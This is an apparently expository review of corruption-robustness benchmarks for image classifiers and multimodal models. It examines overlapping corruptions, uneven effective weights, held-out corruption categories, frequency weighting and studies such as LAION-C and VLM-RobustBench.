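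Balanced sets of twelve corruptions had a higher correlation than ImageNet-C's fifteen, and sets of only six did too, by a small margin, so the improvement doesn't come simply from using more corruptions. ImageNet-Syn2Nat's correlation equals the average for the largest generated sets, which suggests that it is typical of what the method produces.

ImageNet-C is better than ImageNet-Syn2Nat at predicting robustness on ImageNet-V2, a repeat of ImageNet's original data collection, with a correlation of 0.857 compared with 0.785. On the other four sets, ImageNet-Syn2Nat has the higher average correlation, at about 0.74 compared with about 0.66. On this evidence, a developer who expects ordinary new photographs has no reason to switch to ImageNet-Syn2Nat, but one who expects sketches, renditions or unusual viewpoints might.

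ImageNet-C's 0.857 is much higher than the correlation of 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found for the same photographs. However, the two groups tested different networks, and Taori and colleagues first removed the variation that clean accuracy could predict, which left much less to explain. The comparison of ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Syn2Nat would be worth repeating with that correction.

A difference of 0.046 is also small for a sample of 21 models. If the models were independent, a single correlation of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.47 to 0.89. This is only a rough guide, because each published figure averages five correlations, and because testing both benchmarks on the same models makes the difference between them more precise than either value alone. Laugros and colleagues don't report whether the difference is statistically significant. Generating 1,000 benchmarks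 reduces the uncertainty from which corruptions were drawn, but not from which 21 models were tested.

They also tested their design rules and the finished benchmark on the same five sets of real images. A stronger test would use new models and new images, such as the photographs taken with different camera settings in ImageNet-ES.

The choice of candidates is still a matter of judgement. If none of the forty candidates resembled lens flare, clustering would not add one that did. If ten of them were versions of a blank patch, K-means might put those in their own category, and a balanced benchmark would then give blank patches a sixth of the weight. Clustering removes the arbitrary effect of including three types of noise instead of one, but it can't determine which categories a benchmark should have.

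### Other remedies

Several other approaches solve parts of the problem, often at less cost.

| Remedy | What it needs | What it improves | What it doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing evenly from overlap categories | A trained network for each candidate | Balance and coverage among the candidates | Corruptions unlike any candidate |
| Choosing corruptions unlike an existing set | One ordinary network and some images | Coverage beyond that set | Balance within the new set |
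| Holding back corruption types | Groups of corruptions that don't overlap | Protection against tuning to the test | How much each type should count |
| Weighting by expected frequency | Data from the intended use | Relevance to that use | Unfamiliar corruptions |
| Reporting each category | A sensible set of categories | Visibility of gains and losses | Which model is best overall |
| Reporting the worst category | A sensible set of categories | Protection against double counting | Performance on everything else |

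#### Choosing unlike corruptions

Mintun and colleagues chose the ten corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar because they change a network's features differently from those in ImageNet-C. Comparing features takes much less computation than overlapping scores, because it requires only one ordinary network and no training on the candidate corruptions. In their related measurements of training transformations on CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 images reduced the typical random variation in a distance to about 5%.

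However, the procedure compares the new corruptions with the old ones, not with each other, so it doesn't guarantee a balanced set. For example, in Mintun and colleagues' published results for eight versions of ResNet-50, the errors on concentric sine waves and on waves of a single frequency have a correlation of 0.94, so the two corruptions probably test much the same thing.

Two of the ten corruptions, blue noise and single-frequency waves, also account for much of the difference measured between training methods. The networks' errors have a standard deviation of about 12 points on each of these two, and no more than 6 on any other corruption.

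The distance measure can also be wrong. Mintun and colleagues point out that blue noise is conceptually similar to ImageNet-C's impulse noise, yet the two are far apart by their measure. They suggest this may be because impulse noise adds bright pixels while their blue noise adds dark ones. All seven robust training methods reduced the error on blue noise, by 8 to 34 points, as expected if it is related to the noises in ImageNet-C. A designer who uses feature distances would do well to check the most surprising choices with a small training experiment.

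#### Holding back corruption types

Machine learning researchers normally divide their data into sets for training, tuning and final testing. Mintun and colleagues argue that corruption research needs to divide types of corruption in the same way. In their analogy, the transformations that a method applies during training are the training set, and the benchmark's corruptions are the test set. Several training methods use only about ten basic operations, and ImageNet-C has only fifteen corruptions, so it is easy to fit a method to the test by accident.

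They recommend tuning on one group of corruptions and testing on a dissimilar group, with both applied to the same ImageNet validation images. ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions are too similar to the main fifteen for this purpose. Gaussian blur, for example, is close to defocus blur.

Researchers still use the four extras this way. *BIRD: Behavior Induction via Representation-structure Distillation* (2025) transfers robustness from a teacher network to a student. It trains the teachers on the main fifteen corruptions and tests the students on the other four, one from each family. *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* (2026) does the reverse, using the extras of CIFAR-100-C to tune the methods it compares and the main fifteen to test them. In both procedures, no corruption is on both lists, but both lists include noise, so a method that is good at noise benefits on both.

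A designer who has sorted corruptions into overlap categories can improve the test by holding a whole category out of training. If a network trains on Gaussian and impulse noise and is then tested on shot noise, its score shows how well robustness carries over between similar corruptions. If it trains on no noise at all, the score is better evidence of how it handles unfamiliar corruptions. Both are useful to know, but researchers should state which one a score measures.

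Holding back a corruption category becomes less effective over time, because researchers who see the results on it will start to design methods that do well on it. With only six categories, there are few others to replace it. One solution is to rotate them by tuning on five, testing on the sixth, and repeating until each category has been the test once. This takes a lot of compute for methods that are slow to train.

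#### Weighting by expected frequency

A designer who knows where people will use a model can weight the corruptions by how often they occur there. If $p_{c,s}$ is the share of pictures with corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and $p_0$ is the share of clean pictures, the expected error of model $f$ is

$$S^{f}=p_0\,E^{f}_{\mathrm{clean}}+\sum_{c,s}p_{c,s}\,E^{f}_{s,c}$$

The shares add up to 1. This estimate accounts for overlap automatically, since dividing noise into three kinds also divides its share of the pictures among them. It also weights the severities realistically.

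It is difficult to find out how common each corruption is in real use. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) criticises the standard measures for assuming that all conditions are equally likely, and suggests estimating the real likelihoods from image metadata or from measurements such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio. Calculating that ratio requires a clean copy of the picture, which is seldom available for pictures from everyday use. Metadata is more practical because many cameras record the shutter speed and the sensor's sensitivity, and a long exposure in dim light makes motion blur more likely.

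A newer approach looks at the pictures themselves. *Robust-GCD* (2026) describes a method that works out which unlabelled images are corrupted and which synthetic corruption would produce similar damage. It first measures an image's fine detail, $v_i$, by applying a filter that responds to sharp changes between neighbouring pixels and taking the variance of the result. It then compares the logarithm of $v_i$ with the values for clean images:

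$$z_i=\frac{\log v_i-\mathrm{med}}{\mathrm{MAD}}$$

Here med is the median for the clean images and MAD is their median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. Suppose the median is 5.0 and the MAD is 0.5. A blurred image with a value of 3.5 has a $z_i$ of −3, and a noisy one with a value of 6.5 has a $z_i$ of +3. The method flags both because it uses only the absolute value of $z_i$.

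The filter can't detect changes in brightness, contrast or saturation, so *Robust-GCD* adds a separate quality detector for those. It is meant to help a model learn from damaged images, not to set a benchmark's weights. But if it proved accurate on real photographs, a designer could run it on a sample of images from the intended use and count how often each corruption appeared.

Estimating how common a rare corruption is takes a large sample. If 20 pictures in a sample of 1,000 are foggy, the true share could be roughly 1% to 3%, so fog's weight could be wrong by half. The same review notes that natural phenomena differ in their consequences, which the weights should reflect too. If fog affects 2% of pictures and blur affects 10%, but a mistake on a foggy picture does ten times as much harm as a mistake on a blurred one, fog should count for twice as much as blur.

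Frequency weights are also a poor choice for estimating robustness to unknown corruptions, because a corruption that no one has recorded gets a weight of zero.

#### Reporting categories and the worst case

The cheapest remedy is to publish more than one number. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) tests networks trained with random pixel noise. It reports the average error over nineteen corruptions and also the average over the fifteen that aren't noise. A reader can then see how much of an improvement comes from damage similar to the training images, and can even recover the average error on the four noises:

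$$\bar{E}_{\mathrm{noise}}=\frac{19\,\bar{E}_{\mathrm{all}}-15\,\bar{E}_{\mathrm{other}}}{4}$$

If the overall average error were 30% and the average without noise were 32%, the error on noise would be 22.5%. The overall average alone would not show that the network was much better at noise than at the other corruptions.

Researchers could report the average for each of the six overlap categories, so that a method that does better on noise but worse on fog would show a gain in one category and a loss in another. But six averages don't show which model is best overall, which people comparing many models usually want to know.

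For a developer who wants a classifier with no serious weakness, the score on the worst category can be more useful than the average. Adding a second and third type of noise to a benchmark changes the average but usually has little effect on the worst category's score. In Laugros and colleagues' results, ANT beats AugMix on average over ImageNet-C but has a higher error on its weaker group of corruptions, 68 against 66, so this developer might prefer AugMix.

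The drawback of a worst-case score is that one category determines it entirely. If a designer includes an extremely difficult corruption, it could be the worst case for every model, and improvements on other corruptions would not change the score. Dividing by a baseline's errors reduces this problem but makes the score depend on the baseline. Even so, the worst score was a slightly better predictor than the average in Agnihotri and colleagues' street-scene study.

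### What researchers use in practice

None of these remedies has replaced the original list. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods for continually adjusting a model while it is in use, still lists ImageNet-C, with its fifteen corruptions, among the field's widely used tests. The owner of the ImageNet-Syn2Nat code archived it on 20 April 2026, so people can read and copy it, but no one maintains it there.

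Researchers probably keep the standard list because changing it would prevent them from comparing their results with years of published scores. Some of the smaller sets in current use are less balanced than ImageNet-C. For example, *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery* tests models on CUB-C, a set of bird photographs with seven types of corruption. Three of these are types of noise, so noise has 43% of the nominal weight, compared with 20% in ImageNet-C.

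Some recent work selects the test questions instead of the corruptions. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) starts with 4,000 questions about pictures and keeps those whose answers are most sensitive to corruption. The resulting test, BENCH-C, makes differences between models easier to see, but its questions are less typical of the original pool, with a larger share about web pages, maps and charts and a smaller share about driving. Selecting questions also doesn't correct an unbalanced list of corruptions.

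### A procedure for building a corruption set

A practitioner could combine these methods as follows:

1. Look through a few hundred pictures from the intended use and list the damage in them. Add some corruptions that aren't on that list, such as borders, colour shifts and partial obstruction, to test for unexpected weaknesses.
2. Set the severities by how much they visibly change the image, from mild to strong, and discard any at which people can no longer give the correct label.
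3. Train a small network with each candidate and measure how far this helps or harms performance on the others. Keep the two directions separate, along with any negative values, and repeat some of the training to see how much the results vary. If this costs too much, use feature distances from one ordinary network as a rough substitute.
4. Sort the candidates into categories. Check that the members of each category really do overlap, and split up any group of leftovers.
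5. Draw the same number of corruptions from each category. Two is a reasonable choice, since larger sets brought little further benefit in Laugros and colleagues' experiments.
6. Set aside at least one whole category before developing or tuning a model, and use it only for the final test.
7. Report clean accuracy, the error for each category and the worst category. If data on the intended use are available, add an average weighted by frequency and consequences.
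8. Draw several more sets from the same categories and rank the models on each. If two models keep changing places, treat them as tied.

Researchers who need to compare their results with older work can run ImageNet-C as well and report that score separately.

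## Do the same problems affect web-trained models and newer benchmarks?

Newer benchmarks still contain overlapping corruptions and uneven weights. Web-trained models are also harder to evaluate, because a training set of hundreds of millions of web images probably includes many blurry, grainy and heavily compressed pictures. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones.

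### How training data changes the test

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions, but researchers can follow that advice only if they know what their training data contain. Web collections such as LAION-400M, which has about 400 million captioned images, are too large to check by eye. Li, Klein and colleagues (*LAION-C*, 2025) searched LAION-400M for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related concepts. They easily found images that resemble corruptions from all four families (noise, blur, weather and digital damage).

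The search shows that such pictures exist, but not how common they are or how much they help a model. ImageNet's own photographs also came from the internet, and some are blurred or badly compressed, so web collections differ from it only in degree. Researchers could measure the effect of exposure by removing the corrupted pictures from a web collection, training a model on the rest and comparing it with one trained on the full collection.

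Exposure to the test corruptions during training undermines Hendrycks and Dietterich's more ambitious aim of using fifteen corruptions to estimate performance on corruptions a model has never seen. It isn't a problem for every use of the score, though. An app that receives compressed photographs from its users needs a model that handles them well, whether through general robustness or because it saw many compressed images in training.

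### How LAION-C works

Li and colleagues built LAION-C from six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web:

- Mosaic divides the picture into tiles and replaces each with part of another photograph of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts random regions sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
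- Geometric shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers scatters small pieces of other photographs over it.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five intensity levels. Li and colleagues set these so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer would fall to chance at the highest level. They merged 285 ImageNet classes into sixteen broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could do the same task as the models. With 273 pictures per class, the benchmark has 131,040 distorted images, and guessing gives 6.25% accuracy.

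The evaluation covered 58 vision models. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 19.9%, a very large transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images averaged 57.3%, and the best model, EVA-Giant, averaged 67.5%. Web data alone didn't guarantee a better score. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K averaged 47.1%, while one pretrained on LAION averaged 36.4%. But the LAION model also divides pictures into coarser patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

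### Is LAION-C really less familiar?

Besides the search, Li and colleagues give two kinds of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. One is that LAION-C is harder for modern models. On versions of both benchmarks with the same sixteen classes, these models score high on ImageNet-C but much lower and less evenly on LAION-C.

Difficulty is a poor measure of novelty, however, because a familiar blur can hide an object completely and an unfamiliar distortion can have little effect on accuracy. Li and colleagues also deliberately made the highest levels of LAION-C almost impossible, so the low scores partly reflect that choice. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem in ImageNet-C-bar by matching its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C.

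Their other evidence is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a network extracts from two collections of images. If the features have averages $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance between two sets of images is zero when their averages and covariances are the same. The distance from LAION images is about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C, which supports the claim that LAION-C is less like web data than ImageNet-C is.

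But the features come from CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions. Its features may carry little information about blur because captions seldom mention it, which would make blurred pictures seem close to ordinary ones. Li and colleagues also don't give the distance for undistorted ImageNet photographs, so we can't tell how much of the 40 or the 70 comes from the corruptions.

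A comparison of averages can also miss rare pictures. If one LAION-400M image in 10,000 looked like a photo mosaic, a model could learn from 40,000 examples, but those examples would hardly change the collection's average. Mintun and colleagues' mixtures of noise and blur showed the same problem. Photo mosaics and glitch art are established styles, but Li and colleagues report searching LAION only for ImageNet-C's corruptions, not for these styles.

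Web-trained models have therefore probably had less exposure to the kinds of distortion in LAION-C. If so, the best models' high scores are encouraging, because they suggest that exposure to ordinary blur and noise isn't the only reason these models are robust.

### Does it separate models better?

Li and colleagues report that LAION-C separates models better than other benchmarks. For nine models pretrained on LAION's two-billion-image collection, the standard deviation of accuracy was about 27% on LAION-C and averaged about 10% on other common test sets.

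The 27% probably exaggerates the differences between models, because the calculation covers all intensity levels and accuracy falls steeply from one level to the next. The paper lists overall scores of 57.3%, 54.8%, 42.3% and 36.4% for four models with this pretraining, and their standard deviation is only about 10 points. That spread is still useful, and it matters more than the spread across levels when choosing between models.

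The two benchmarks also rank models somewhat differently. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's tau between the rankings was 0.66. If there are no ties, this means that about 17% of model pairs swap order between the two benchmarks.

### Can anyone recognise the pictures?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the large LAION-pretrained transformer on more than 336,000 distorted training images to check that the distortions leave enough information to identify the class. The model's average accuracy rose from 57% to 88%, and it reached at least 80% on every distortion except stickers, where it scored 67%.

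Most of the pictures still contain clues to the right answer, but the clues need not come from the object. Stickers hide about 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues think some models use the visible background instead. At the highest level, even the fine-tuned network got only 14% of the sticker images right, so those images are of very little use for measuring robustness.

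Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each person saw 600 pictures for 2.5 seconds each, and had 2 seconds after each picture to choose a class. This gave 11,400 trials in total. The table compares the participants' accuracy with that of 16 vision models and two multimodal models, which accept both pictures and text.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person | Best vision model | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
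|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |

The best models do about as well as the best people on the first three distortions and far better on the others. Li and colleagues call this a paradigm shift because people used to do much better than models on distorted images.

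Comparing the best model with the best person favours the models, though. Each person saw only two distortions, so this compares the best of many models with the best of about six people on each distortion. The average person is a fairer comparison for the large gaps. On the luminance checkerboard, the average person scored 53%, well below both multimodal models.

Models and people also make different mistakes. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

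$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pictures that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If they each get 60% right, they should agree on 52% of pictures by chance. If they actually agree on 64%, $\kappa$ is 0.25. The measured values were no higher than about 0.45; a value of 1 would mean they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures.

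GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are 2024 models that newer ones have replaced. Published LAION-C scores for 2026 models are hard to find, so the last two columns are weak evidence of how current multimodal systems perform.

### Is LAION-C balanced?

Although LAION-C gives its six distortions equal nominal weight, their effective weights are unequal. Li and colleagues don't report correlations between the distortions, but they do report accuracies for sixteen vision models. These are enough to estimate the effective weights roughly, using the covariance between accuracy on each distortion and the average score.

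| Distortion | Standard deviation across models (points) | Share of the variance in the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Luminance checkerboard | 27.3 | 26% |
| Glitched | 23.4 | 22% |
| Geometric shapes | 23.0 | 19% |
| Vertical lines | 12.5 | 12% |
| Stickers | 14.5 | 12% |
| Mosaic | 10.1 | 9% |

The luminance checkerboard influences the overall score almost three times as much as mosaic does, mainly because the models differ so much on it.

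Model performance on mosaic, glitched, vertical lines and luminance checkerboard is also strongly correlated, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.96. Much of this comes from differences in general quality, since six of the sixteen models are older networks trained only on ImageNet that do badly on almost everything. Controlling for clean accuracy lowers the correlations to between 0.50 and 0.82. These four distortions may therefore partly test the same ability, though the sample is small and the models also differ in size and training data.

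Without two BEiT v2 transformers, the correlation between scores on geometric shapes and scores on stickers is 0.94, as one would expect because both corruptions hide most of the object. With them, it is only 0.52, because the two models score between 11% and 12% on geometric shapes, worse than ResNet-50, but have some of the highest scores on stickers.

Those two results may be errors. For the large transformer before fine-tuning, one of the paper's tables gives 64% on geometric shapes and 25% on stickers. In another table, the results for the five levels average about 12% and 45%, much like the BEiT scores. Until Li and colleagues explain the discrepancy, readers can't tell from the published figures whether LAION-C tests occlusion once or twice.

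Li and colleagues fine-tuned their network on all six distortions together, which shows that a network can learn them but not whether learning one helps with another. A better check would be to train a separate network on each distortion and test it on the other five.

### Familiar corruptions can still be useful

Even if a model was trained on many blurry pictures, its response to synthetic blur can show which images are difficult for it. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used synthetic corruptions to choose the pictures most worth testing with a real camera.

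They applied nine types of corruption at two severities to the 1,000 ImageNet pictures used to make ImageNet-ES and ImageNet-ES Diverse, two datasets of displayed and printed pictures photographed with different camera settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it classified correctly when clean and ranked them from lowest to highest by the average probability it gave the right class after corruption.

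The first 20% of the ranking by corruption results contained 67% of the failures on mildly altered photographs of a screen and 45% of those on photographs of prints. Ranking by confidence on the clean pictures found 58% and 36%, while choosing at random would find about 20%. When Wei and colleagues swapped the corruption results between pictures of the same class, the ranking became less useful, so the results carry information about individual pictures beyond their class.

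The classifiers include both image–text models and conventional ones, so these averages don't show how well the method works for web-trained models alone. The study is also narrower than a benchmark because it predicts which pictures one model will get wrong, not which model will be more robust.

### Suites for detection, segmentation and stereo vision

Researchers have reused ImageNet-C's list of corruptions for tasks other than image classification. According to Agnihotri and colleagues, Michaelis and colleagues used it for object detection on the MS-COCO, PASCAL VOC and Cityscapes datasets. Agnihotri and colleagues then used the same fifteen corruptions for segmentation and disparity estimation.

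All these suites therefore use ImageNet-C's three noises, four blurs, four weather effects and four digital effects, and start with its imbalance towards noise and blur. Agnihotri and colleagues justify the choice by citing the corruptions' established use, the lack of labelled stereo photographs of bad weather, and their own segmentation results on real bad weather. These reasons don't show that the fifteen corruptions test different abilities or that their proportions suit the new tasks.

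A corruption that is valid for image classification can be invalid for another task. After an elastic transformation, a picture of a frog still has the correct class label, but the frog's outline has moved, so a pixel-by-pixel label map may no longer match. In stereo vision, stretching the two pictures differently changes the correct disparity. Benchmark designers have to adjust the labels or leave such corruptions out.

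The scoring formula can also make an imbalance worse. A classifier's error rate can't exceed 100%, but error in disparity estimation is a distance in pixels and has no such limit. Agnihotri and colleagues average this error over all fifteen corruptions without dividing by a baseline. Suppose a model has an error of 100 pixels on each of the three noises, as some models nearly do, and 5 pixels on each of the other twelve corruptions. Its average error is 24 pixels, and the noises account for 83% of that.

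Results for each family of corruptions are more informative than the average. On computer-generated scenes, all four models tested did fairly well on digital corruptions and badly on noise. In snow, frost and fog, the two newer transformer models did worse than the two older convolutional ones, although the transformers were more accurate on clean pictures. The average could easily hide this weakness in bad weather, which a developer of a driving system would need to know about.

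### Multimodal language models

Some benchmarks for multimodal models extend ImageNet-C's list of corruptions. *VLM-RobustBench*, for example, applies 49 corruptions to questions about pictures, including close counterparts of all nineteen in ImageNet-C.

| Category | Number | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 4 | Gaussian, shot, speckle, salt-and-pepper |
| Blur | 5 | Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass, zoom |
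| Weather | 5 | fog, frost, snow, rain, spatter |
| Digital | 2 | JPEG, pixelation |
| Geometric | 5 | rotation, shear, affine, perspective, elastic |
| Occlusion | 3 | centre, random, grid |
| Colour and tone | 10 | more and less brightness, contrast, saturation and gamma; hue shift; colour jitter |
| Resolution | 5 | downsampling, upsampling, sharpening, posterising, solarising |
| Added content | 3 | text, watermark, border |
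| Without severities | 7 | greyscale, inverted colours, equalised tones, automatic contrast, swapped colour channels, two flips |

Noise and blur make up 18% of this list, compared with 47% of ImageNet-C. Colour is now the largest group at 31%, with ten corruptions in its own category and five more in the last category. The paper explains that the corruptions represent real-world damage, but it doesn't test whether they overlap.

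The larger list of corruptions revealed a weakness that ImageNet-C's list would not have revealed. Strong upsampling, which enlarges a picture by interpolation, lowered accuracy on the MMBench questions by 26 to 34 points for all nine models in the main comparison. Strong JPEG compression lowered accuracy by less than one point on average for the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 models.

JPEG compression may have little effect because the models saw many compressed images during web training. But enlarged images are also common on the web, so exposure doesn't explain the whole pattern. The researchers suggest that geometric changes disrupt the small patches into which these models divide an image. They didn't test either explanation by changing a model's training data or architecture.

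Average accuracy lost at the highest severity, in points, gives a hint of overlap.

| Model family | Shot noise | Pixelation | Downsampling | Upsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 5.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 28.7 |
| Molmo2 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 6.7 | 33.5 |
| InternVL3.5 | 12.4 | 13.0 | 9.7 | 30.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 12.9 | 11.4 | 8.8 | 32.1 |

InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 lose more than the other two model families on noise, pixelation and downsampling, but not consistently more on upsampling. Noise and pixelation also overlapped in convolutional networks, so the same grouping may hold here, but four families, one of them with a single model, are too few to establish that.

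The mix of corruptions hardly affects the mean corruption error (mCE) on these questions, because most of the corruptions do so little harm that the score mainly reflects clean accuracy. The best model, Qwen3-VL-30B, gets 9.3% of the clean questions wrong, compared with 14.7% for the reference model, Gemma 3. The ratio of these error rates is 63%, almost the same as Qwen3-VL-30B's mCE of 62.9%. Across all nine models, clean error and mCE have a correlation of 0.97. The loss of accuracy on each corruption is a better measure of how much that corruption hurts.

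The severity presets also don't reliably match how much a corruption lowers scores. Mild glass blur lowered the models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6. For Qwen3-VL, glass blur caused a larger drop at the lowest severity (7.0 points) than at the highest (4.1). The preset changes how much smoothing the algorithm applies, so a higher setting may partly smooth away the scrambled pixels that cause the model's errors.

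Designers of benchmarks that ask questions about pictures also have to check that a corruption leaves the answer unchanged. A mirrored picture still shows the same frog, but the right answer to "What is to the left of the frog?" may change. Inverting the colours can change the answer to a question about colour. Some of the answers counted as wrong in the average losses of 6.9 points for horizontal flips and 10.1 points for inverted colours may therefore have been correct for the altered picture.

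Other multimodal suites stay closer to ImageNet-C. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* groups its nineteen corruptions into noise, blur, weather, digital damage and changes in light or colour, and uses ImageNet-C's five severity levels. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) also adapts ImageNet-C and keeps its grouping of corruptions by family.

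*On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a way to choose corruptions for each application. The researchers gave GPT-4o a description of the application and a list of available corruptions, asked it several times which were relevant, and kept those that most of its answers included. They report that the selections were stable and suited the applications.

The stability of GPT-4o's choices is weak evidence here, because the setting used makes its answers nearly repeatable. Choosing relevant corruptions also doesn't prevent double counting. For a night-time security camera, GPT-4o could reasonably choose three kinds of noise, but a designer would still have to measure how much they overlap before deciding how much each should count.
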